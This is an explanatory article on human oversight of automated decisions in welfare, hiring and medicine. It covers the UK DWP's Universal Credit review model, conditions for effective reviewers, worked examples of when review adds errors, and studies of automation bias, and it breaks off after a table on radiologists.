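# Human oversight of AI decisions in organisations, and why it is hard to add after an incident

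## What is human oversight of an AI decision?

Human oversight of an AI decision means that an organisation assigns people to monitor an automated system and lets them change, stop or reverse what it does to reduce harm. Welfare departments, banks, employers and health insurers use such systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or medical cover, and they often say that a human checks the result. This can mean that an official approves every decision before it takes effect, or that nobody looks at a decision until the person affected complains.

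### A benefit claim, from flag to payment

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age with low or no earnings. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), 8.5% of what the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent on it in 2025-26 was overpayment. Fraud accounted for most of this, at 6.8% of spending. The rest came from claimants' honest mistakes and from official error, meaning a delay, a wrong action or a mistaken assessment by a public body.

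Staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions re-examine claims in Targeted Case Reviews to find wrong payments. In late 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department's most senior official, Dame Sarah Healey, described the model as a way to prioritise cases, with human judgement still at the centre.

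In an ordinary case, the model would process data about a claim and flag it for review. An official would then open the review, and the claimant would get a letter or online message requesting proof of entitlement. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, the claimant has 14 days to supply it or risks losing the benefit. Some of the documents may be years old. The official reads what arrives and leaves the payment alone, changes it or closes the claim. If nothing arrives in time, the money can stop even if the claim was correct. The claimant may never learn why the review began, because DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

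According to the Lab, 21% of reviews identify a payment error, so nearly four in five of the people reviewed had to prove that a correct payment was correct. The new model's value depends on whether it finds more errors per review than other ways of choosing claims, and the 21% figure is little evidence of that because it covers the whole review programme. There is less evidence on what a review is like for the claimant. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been reviewed and came away doubtful that the process can stay fair as it expands. Interviews with 22 people can show how a review goes wrong but are too few to show how often that happens.

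### Who decides, and who only appears to

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. A decision-support system offers a recommendation, score or selection and leaves the final decision to a person. By DWP's account, the trial model is a decision-support system.

A system's recommendation can become a decision without anyone noticing. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force. From 2017 its officers used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough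 checking or to miss what the system does not flag, can cause this. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

DWP's trial raises a further difficulty, because the department promises only that staff will always make the decisions "on cases selected for targeted case review". Once selected, a claimant has to meet a deadline, search for documents and worry that they might lose income. A careful official can prevent a wrong outcome, but by then the claimant has already been through the review.

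Official statements need the same careful reading. In *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), a written answer to an MP in October 2026, the minister Lilian Greenwood said that DWP does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. This is compatible with the trial, because a Targeted Case Review checks accuracy and a fraud investigation is a separate step. The word "directly" means the statement does not rule out a model picking a claim that an official later refers for investigation.

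The provider is the body that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. A department that builds and uses its own model is both. A reviewer is the person who checks a single output, before or after it takes effect, and an override is the reviewer's departure from that output. An incident is an event, or a series of decisions, in which the system's use harmed people or nearly did. A retrofit adds oversight, arrangements for handling incidents, or redress (a corrected decision, repayment or compensation) to a system already in use.

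### Fixed rules and learned models

Automated decisions do not require AI. Some systems apply rules that a person wrote, and DWP has a new one alongside its machine learning trial. Under an Act that became law in December 2025, the department can require banks to check benefit claimants' accounts against a list of indicators. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* gives the two indicators that DWP has made public: more than £16,000 in savings while claiming Universal Credit, and an apparent stay abroad of over four weeks while receiving Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes. The department has since issued its first notice to banks. It stresses in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing.

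An official who receives such a flag can check whether the balance was above £16,000 and, if it was, ask whether the money belonged to the claimant. The rule may still be a poor guide in a particular case, and most of the list is secret, so secrecy is not unique to machine learning. But somebody in the department can read the rule and work out how it will apply to any claim.

A learned model has no such line to read. DWP has used one since 2022 on requests for advances, which are loans for new claimants awaiting their first Universal Credit payment. Departmental documents quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* call it "a supervised machine learning classifier", which means that its developers trained it on past cases with known outcomes. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes the process. The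 algorithm searches data from old claims for patterns that go along with fraud or error. The resulting model scores new claims, and an official reviews those with high scores. The official then clears the claim for payment or sends it for further investigation, and the outcome goes back into the algorithm.

A high score therefore means that a claim resembles past claims that turned out badly, but it does not identify anything wrong with this one. The last step of the cycle uses the reviewer's conclusions to train the next version of the model. If officials tend to confirm weak flags, the model can learn to repeat their mistakes. If they examine only flagged claims, it learns little about the errors it missed.

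Several of the best-documented incidents in public administration involved fixed rules or data matching. They are still good evidence about much of what happens after a case is flagged, because the surrounding organisation is the same. It has officials with queues of cases, letters, debts, a complaints desk, and files that may or may not record what happened. These incidents also show how one mistake can affect many cases, which can happen even when people apply a flawed instruction by hand. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, DWP has promised to correct the records of 26,000 carers whom it wrongly listed as overpaid because its guidance was flawed, and it must go through 200,000 cases to find them.

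People cannot learn from such incidents how to notice problems in a system whose behaviour nobody wrote down. A wrong rule is wrong in the same way every time, and correcting it means rewriting a sentence or a line of code. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that with learned models the warning signs may be probabilistic, drift over time or appear only in aggregate, and that the repair can involve retraining the model or changing the data that feeds it.

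### A working definition and three layers

Gaube and colleagues wrote their framework because organisations and regulators kept referring to human oversight without specifying what it meant. They define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and must intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that the organisation has named these people, trained them and given them the role, so someone who happens to be near the system and might notice a problem does not count.

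Under this definition, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the human must recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the human and system together do better than either would alone. Stopping wrong outputs is not enough for synergy, because an official who overrode every flag would stop all the wrong ones but make the model useless.

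The framework separates the task from the oversight of the task. In the Universal Credit case, the task is to establish whether a payment is right, and the official who reads the evidence performs it. That official also oversees the model only if the department has assigned them that role, so that they can judge whether a flag was sound and act on flags that were not. "A member of staff makes the decision" describes only the task, so an organisation can truthfully say it even when nobody oversees the model.

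Oversight is a loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and watch the effect. Gaube and colleagues argue that at least three layers of people should run this loop, because each layer has access to different information.

In real-time oversight, a person reviews individual AI outputs before they cause harm. Examples are a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, or a welfare caseworker reviewing a decision on one claim. Only at this level can the reviewer see the person's circumstances, such as a lodger's rent that looks like undeclared income or a bank statement that explains a gap. The caseworker's review is a real check only if they have the time, information and authority to act on those circumstances.

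Systemic oversight means looking for patterns across many outputs. It is the job of developers, data analysts and the managers who can retrain or withdraw the model. Suppose that older people make up a tenth of claimants and a fifth of those flagged. A caseworker with thirty flagged files would have about six from older people, and nothing in any of the six would look odd, because the imbalance is visible only in the totals. DWP's advances model produced a real pattern of this sort. The department's own fairness analysis found that the model disproportionately referred older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, according to Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud*.

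It matters who analyses an AI system. Neil Couling, then the DWP director general responsible for fraud, promised MPs that analysts from outside the teams running the system would oversee the analyses against independent standards, and that Parliament would see publishable results. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* quotes the promise. The model was already in production, so the promise amounted to a small retrofit.

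Compliance oversight means enforcing the organisation's legal and contractual obligations. Compliance officers, data protection staff and internal auditors do this work, and their role lets them see where the organisation's conduct differs from its commitments. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to order the retraining of a model. In the welfare case, someone in this role would ask whether referral rates by age, disability or nationality are consistent with equality law. The MP who prompted Greenwood's answer had asked for almost exactly those figures, by year and by protected characteristic, but the answer contained none of them.

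The layers of oversight depend on one another. A caseworker who keeps seeing the same mistaken flag cannot fix the model but can report the pattern to someone who can.

### Three points at which a human can act

The layers describe who oversees. A separate question is when, and for the claimant the timing often matters more.

A human has the best chance of preventing harm when they must approve a decision before it takes effect, so the EDPS treats the period when a system is running but its output has not yet taken effect as the critical window. DWP's advances model worked this way. DWP told a parliamentary committee that, over about three years, the model identified some 7,000 high-risk requests that an agent then reviewed and rejected. People were therefore involved in the process, but working out how often they disagreed with the model would require the number of flagged requests they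 approved.

In the Universal Credit case, an official's approval can prevent a wrongly flagged claimant from losing money through a mistaken finding. It has no effect on claims the model failed to flag, because no official reviews them. It also protects a claimant only if the harm would occur after the official's decision. For a time, DWP suspended payment on flagged claims while staff investigated, so people with valid claims went unpaid before any decision was made. The department ended routine suspensions after complaints from claimants and elected representatives, according to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*.

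Monitoring with power to intervene is a looser arrangement, in which the system's outputs take effect without individual sign-off while somebody watches and can halt or change the process. It suits the selection stage of the trial, where the errors that matter are a falling hit rate or a skew against one group. Monitoring can also reveal missed errors if the monitors look beyond the flagged cases. The National Audit Office explains that DWP bases its annual estimates of fraud and error on a statistical sample of claims, and such a sample can include wrong payments that no model flagged. However, monitoring detects problems late, because a pattern shows only after many cases, and by then the people in those cases have already had their reviews.

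Oversight requires the power to intervene, and an analyst who can only write a report is an observer. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, at least addressed the right question, whether the model should continue in operation as a reasonable and proportionate control.

Review on complaint comes last and starts only when the person harmed complains. It can catch errors in a particular case that the other checks missed, including mistakes by the officials themselves. It rarely helps people who do not know that an error occurred or who lack the strength to pursue it. Because it examines only the individual case, the process that produced the error may continue.

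Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) follows one claimant, a 64-year-old in Bristol, through the complaints process. The article does not report that a model selected her, but her experience is evidence about complaints either way. A review from August 2024 to July 2025 ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. She complained, and the Independent Case Examiner, which takes complaints that DWP has failed to resolve, found that the department had wrongly advised her about the service charges on her flat. It ordered DWP to apologise and pay her £250. DWP opened another review within three months, despite a six-month minimum gap. It apologised, but restarted the review in March 2026 even though her doctor had told it that she believed the reviews were damaging her mental health. A further review began on 12 November. Later that month the Examiner upheld a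 second complaint, because DWP had not followed up her requests to speak to its welfare team, and on the same day the department told her there would be no more reviews.

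## What does a reviewer need to make a real check?

An official who opens a flagged claim can prevent a mistake only if the department has put them in a position to do so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what that position consists of. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

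- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly, which means reducing risks while giving due weight to the interests of everyone involved.

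All four conditions are necessary, so a well-trained and conscientious reviewer who cannot change a decision does not provide a real check. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different kinds of control. An organisation therefore has to turn the conditions into requirements it can test. The EDPS did part of this in its September 2025 briefing, which lists organisational and technical measures for meeting the same four conditions.

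### Authority to override

Some reviewers can object to a decision but have no power to change it. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. The EDPS describes a profiling algorithm that Polish public employment services used between 2014 and 2019. It sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. In some offices, local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because the managers feared scrutiny from above.

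Reviewers need authority to override the AI without a superior's permission. Requiring a manager's approval discourages overrides, because a reviewer can agree with one click but needs a conversation to disagree. To test whether reviewers have this authority, an organisation can count how many of a month's overrides took effect on the reviewer's decision alone, how many waited for a manager, and how many a manager reversed.

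The organisation must also accept the consequences of an override, such as a delayed payment run or a lost sale. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on large language models, lists this willingness among the things no oversight mechanism can guarantee.

### Evidence and training

According to Gaube and colleagues, epistemic access can fail in three ways. The warning sign may be missing from what the reviewer sees, or the reviewer may overlook it or misread it. More data helps only when the sign is missing. A clearer screen helps reviewers notice the sign, and training helps them interpret it.

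For a benefit claim, the reviewer needs the original documents and a way to contact the claimant. A reviewer who sees only a risk score and the system's summary can check whether the two are consistent, but cannot find out that the bank account on the claim belongs to somebody else. An organisation can test for this by auditing stored decisions for missing evidence.

Even a complete file may not be enough if the reviewer reads it after seeing the system's answer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The score anchors the judge by drawing attention to facts that fit it, which makes a finding of high risk more likely. Reviewers can avoid this by recording their own view before the output appears, which the EDPS suggests for work that is not urgent. The organisation can then count how often reviewers change their minds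 once they see the output. But the reviewer has to do the whole task again, so the system saves them little time.

The EDPS's technical measures concern what the reviewer sees. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests models designed so that a person can follow them, such as decision trees. For more complex models, it recommends tools that estimate which factors drove a particular decision, along with a confidence score. It warns that explanations can make people rely on a system too much, and that an explanation of routine cases may not reveal which cases the model handles poorly. The screen should be clear and uncluttered, since even a choice of colour can prompt a reviewer to accept a decision hastily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that showing a range instead of a single figure can help reviewers think for themselves.

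The EDPS asks organisations to train reviewers on how the system works, where it is weak, what they are supposed to achieve, which tools they have for intervening, and how to judge a case with no clear right answer. Training should also include real examples of the system's errors, because seeing failures can reduce automation bias. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers who used a risk assessment tool for intimate partner violence reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores, so some followed them uncritically.

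Initial training alone will not keep reviewers competent. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the underlying task and can lose the expertise they need to oversee the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, proposes scheduled practice without AI and a regular test of how many planted faults a reviewer can find unaided. A benefits office could do the same with invented claims.

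### Time and attention

By self-control, Sterz and colleagues mean a reviewer's basic ability to direct their own attention, rather than strength of character. Reviewers lack it when they are exhausted, or when their work is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS interprets self-control more broadly, as the agency to override a system when appropriate, so it also counts fear of the consequences as a lack of self-control.

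The organisation controls much of this through workload and working conditions. The EDPS asks for stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours, and cites social media moderators as a warning. These moderators often work for subcontractors and have seconds to assess each violent or abusive item that an automated system flags, often without mental health support. An organisation can test whether its reviewers have enough time by measuring how long a competent reviewer needs for a proper check and comparing this with the median time its reviewers spend.

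Long runs of correct outputs also weaken attention. Airport security partly remedies this with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that staff are screening and immediately tells them whether they spotted the weapon. The EDPS recommends similar "awareness checkpoints" for people who oversee automated decisions. A benefits office could mix in invented files that each contain a known error. The share that reviewers catch would show whether they are still paying attention, provided the planted errors resemble the system's real ones and reviewers cannot tell that the files are tests.

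### Freedom to disagree

Sterz and colleagues illustrate unfitting intentions with a racist overseer who overrides a university admissions system when it ranks people of colour highly. A well-meaning reviewer can also have conflicting aims. In their example, a human resources manager must guard against unfair rejections and invite only the best candidates to interview. The manager cannot do both if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. The EDPS reports on field experiments on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when those interests were only implicit.

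Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Having to explain their decisions may make reviewers more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they have no good explanation ready. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes asking for a written reason for agreement as well, so that neither answer is easier, and holds that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure staff by throughput.

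Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the view of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI. An organisation can check whether reviewers are penalised by comparing the appraisals and contract renewals of those who override often with those of reviewers who rarely do, allowing for the difficulty of their cases.

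### How a check can increase errors

The numbers in this example are invented. A system issues 1,000 recommendations a day on benefit claims, and 50 of them are wrong. Two reviewers share the checking and work six hours each, which gives them about 43 seconds per case. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking every case would take about 167 hours a day, and the organisation would need 28 reviewers. The EDPS also describes the four-eyes principle, under which a second person reviews each critical decision. If two people fully checked every case in this example, the organisation would need 56 reviewers.

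Suppose the organisation keeps its two reviewers. At their pace, they catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and overturn 4% of the right ones. They correct 30 of the 50 errors, but also overturn 38 of the 950 correct recommendations. The day ends with 58 wrong results, compared with 50 if the system had worked alone. The reviewers judge most cases of both kinds correctly, but there are nineteen times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones, so even a 4% error rate on the correct ones introduces more errors than the reviewers fix.

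Review reduces the number of errors here only if reviewers wrongly overturn fewer than 30 of the 950 correct recommendations, or about 3.2%. The general rule uses three quantities. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn. Review reduces errors when

*f* × (1 − *p*) < *c* × *p*, or equivalently *f* < *c* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

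Reviewers have less room for mistakes when the system is more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and reviewers still caught 60% of those errors, they could overturn at most 0.6% of the correct recommendations before they introduced more errors than they fixed. If 200 were wrong, the limit would be 15%.

The organisation could ask a second reviewer to confirm overrides only. At 68 overrides a day and ten minutes each, this would occupy nearly two more people. If the second reviewers reversed half of the 38 mistaken overrides and kept all 30 good ones, 39 wrong results would remain, which is better than no review. However, checking only overrides makes it harder for the first reviewer to disagree with the AI than to agree with it. The EDPS describes an alternative in which two people assess the same case without seeing each other's decision. This avoids the problem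 but takes more staff time when it covers agreements as well.

So far every error has counted the same. But a wrongful refusal can leave somebody unable to pay the rent, while a wrongful grant costs public money and may hurt the claimant later if the department demands it back. Suppose the organisation judges a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful grant. The same reviewers can then be very useful or very harmful, depending on whether the errors are mostly refusals or grants.

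| Direction of the errors (invented figures) | Weighted harm without review | Weighted harm with review |
|---|---|---|
| The system wrongly refuses 50 people; reviewers wrongly grant 38 claims | 250 | 138 |
| The system wrongly grants 50 claims; reviewers wrongly refuse 38 people | 50 | 210 |

Reviewers can overturn almost 16% of the correct recommendations before review does more harm than good if the system's errors are refusals, but only about 0.6% if its errors are grants. Real systems make both kinds of error, so an organisation has to count them separately. It also has to make a value judgement about how much worse one is than the other, and tell its reviewers what it decided. The EDPS recommends telling reviewers which errors to watch for most, because missing a breast cancer is a more serious mistake than blocking a legitimate bank payment.

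### Which cases should reviewers look at?

Two reviewers with six hours each can make 72 ten-minute checks a day. Suppose 200 of the system's 1,000 recommendations are refusals. The organisation has four simple ways to use its reviewers.

| Cases reviewed (invented figures) | Time per case | What the reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 43 seconds | Errors that take longer to find |
| The 200 refusals | 3.6 minutes | Wrongful grants, and refusals that need a fuller check |
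| The 72 with the lowest confidence scores | 10 minutes | Errors the system makes with high confidence |
| 72 at random | 10 minutes | About 93% of the day's errors |

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading every answer, but all four groups concluded that this could not work. They then proposed checking answers with full or zero marks, unusual answers, marks that would make a student fail, and cases where the model was least confident. Some also chose whatever was easiest or most fun to check. The study did not compare how many errors each strategy caught, but it suggests that an organisation should not leave the choice of what to check entirely to tired reviewers.

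Concentrating on adverse decisions protects the people with the most to lose, but recruiters often give more attention to the successful candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the profile and answers of a successful candidate, while another candidate is rejected at the click of a button because of a low automated score. The regulator had dealt with over 30 employers for its report of March 2026, and according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, it found that employers often relied solely on automated tools without effective human oversight. A reviewer should find good candidates who have been given low scores, but in such a process nobody looks for them.

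Reviewing uncertain cases uses expert time efficiently if the system is more often right when it is more confident. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds alone; if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people and system together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the proposed set. But at 95%, up to 5% of sets may omit the right answer, and if such a set holds only one answer, no reviewer sees the case. The EDPS adds that a system may fail to detect a situation it cannot handle. A fixed rule such as "more than £16,000 in savings" applies to every claim with the same certainty, so reviewers cannot use confidence to decide which cases to check.

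A random sample catches few of a day's errors and, like other monitoring, usually catches them late, but it lets the organisation estimate the system's error rate. Over 20 working days, the two reviewers would examine 1,440 randomly chosen cases and expect to find about 72 errors. If their checks were accurate, the organisation could estimate that rate at roughly 4% to 6%. The other methods cannot provide this estimate, because they examine an unrepresentative set of cases or examine each one too briefly. The EDPS wants samples large and varied enough to reveal worse results for particular groups, more frequent checks where risk is high or confidence is low, and a process for using the findings to change the system. It also wants organisations to collect feedback from the people affected, who may know about errors that do not appear in the files.

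Two reviewers in a benefits office would probably do best to spend most of the day checking refusals and the rest checking a random sample of all cases. Most wrongful grants would still go uncorrected, but the office could use the sample to estimate how many there are.

### What an override rate can tell a manager

Managers can easily count overrides but also easily misread the count. In the worked example, the reviewers override 68 recommendations a day, or 6.8%. A manager who knows that the system is wrong 5% of the time might conclude that the reviewers are vigilant, although 38 of the 68 overrides were mistakes.

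A low override rate is just as ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Suppose such a system were wrong 5% of the time. Perfect reviewers, who overturned every error and nothing else, would agree with it in 95% of cases. Reviewers who overturned a random 5% of cases would agree with it equally often. Out of 1,000 cases with 50 errors, the perfect reviewers would leave no wrong results, while the random reviewers would leave about 95.

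Few overrides may therefore mean that the software is good, but they may also mean that reviewers approve cases unread, that the file lacks the evidence they need, or that managers discourage disagreement, as some did in the Polish job centres. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the override rate with an independently measured error rate, and holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. That rule does little to help assess a reviewer who overrides occasionally. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either. It recommends also looking at the reasons for corrections, the time reviewers spend, and individual cases.

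A manager needs the two rates from the worked example: the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and the share of right outputs that they spoil. Planted errors give an estimate of the catch rate. To estimate both rates from real cases, somebody independent has to re-examine a sample of the overrides and a sample of the agreements. The agreements matter because they include every error the reviewers missed. The EDPS recommends regular external audits that cover how much reviewers depend on the system, what they see and when, and whether the organisation's culture lets them challenge the system.

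### The moral crumple zone

If one of the 20 errors that the hurried reviewers missed becomes a public scandal, the file will show a reviewer's name next to the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure despite having limited control over the automated system, while the system's reputation survives. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea from high-profile accidents and the media coverage around them. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, blame can shift to the operator accidentally or intentionally.

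The four conditions help identify when such blame is misplaced. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. A reviewer with 43 seconds for a ten-minute check lacks epistemic access, so on this account they are not responsible for an error that only the full check would have revealed. A manager may well be responsible for that error if they chose the staffing level and knew how little time it left for each check.

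Operators can still share the fault. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that her distraction had impaired her ability to react and that Uber's design did too little to keep her attentive. An inquiry that examined only the driver's conduct would have left the design unchanged.

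People who lack control may sense it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about a drone crash, and less causally linked to it, than overseers with a meaningful choice. These perceptions do not settle who was at fault, but a reviewer who feels that nothing depends on them may have little reason to look hard at the next case. By contrast, one grader in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues felt that a human had to answer for the marks because "we can't say it is the AI", even though the group had no time to check them all.

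Prevention starts with deciding, before an incident, who is responsible for the conditions of the review as well as its result. Those responsible include the people who set staffing and targets and the people who design the screen. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process, they found by writing down the roles that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. It also helps to store the queue length, the time available and the information on the screen with each approval, and to let reviewers mark a case as unchecked. Otherwise an approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on it or five seconds.

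The EDPS asks for an investigation of root causes after a failure. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the controller had so many alerts and why the procedures did not help. The EDPS also draws on a proposal by Johann Laux of the University of Oxford to build distrust into the institution. Organisations would justify in writing why they use a system, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in oversight decisions, keep each body's mandate narrow, allow challenges in court, and publish tests of how well the oversight works. The EDPS cautions that this may fail where the organisation's norms are biased.

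Organisations can also avoid promising more than their reviewers can do. The organisation in the example can truthfully say that its two reviewers examine 72 cases a day in full. If it says that a human checks every decision, it makes them answerable for the other 928 cases, which they had no time to examine.

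## How often do reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Reviewers miss many of a system's mistakes, but the share varies too much between studies for a single catch rate to be useful. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only about a fifth of mammograms correctly when the software's suggestion was wrong. In another, skin doctors who had already reached the right answer kept it about two-thirds of the time when an AI model gave a different answer. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a reviewer's answer with a known diagnosis. Hiring decisions seldom have a known right answer, so experiments on hiring tend to measure other outcomes, such as whether reviewers remove a system's bias.

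### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending tested whether professionals correct a biased system. It also examined how they weigh company interests against fairness, which is what the EDPS cites it for. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. One was to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. The other was to decide how much of a sum of borrowed money to return, which stood in for repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, unlike the "fair" models.

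In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done at the task.

The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, although the researchers had warned them that relying on a generic model might lead them to discriminate. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the professionals who used them discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models reduced the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

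These professionals often rejected the system's advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points better than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. The discriminatory part of the advice still influenced their choices, so frequent overrides do not necessarily show that reviewers are removing bias.

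Two features of the design limit what an employer can learn from the experiment. The professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the model did, so they had no independent information with which to correct it. They also earned money for picking strong performers but not for being fair. The experiment is therefore good evidence about an organisation that adds a person to the process and assumes fairness will follow, but weaker evidence about trained reviewers whose job is to look for discrimination. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for better guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

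Earlier research raised a different worry, that people follow a system's advice when it fits what they already believe, which is called selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2023 work on public-sector decisions among the studies that point to it. Also in 2023, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement.

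The Joint Research Centre's results complicate this, because the professionals' own preferences affected whom they chose, but no more strongly with AI than without it. Someone who prefers male applicants will agree more often with a model that favours men, even if the model does not influence them. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that decides without AI to detect selective adherence. An organisation that only logs agreements and overrides has no such group.

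### Doctors given wrong advice

Between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors with training in AI would notice bad advice from a chatbot. The 44 doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

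Assessors marked the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice affected only three, so the effect on those three was probably larger. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points.

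However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from the loss of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice, and the trial cannot separate the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make the comparison with baseline performance. Wrong recommendations pushed the participants' accuracy significantly below that baseline.

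*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
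|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

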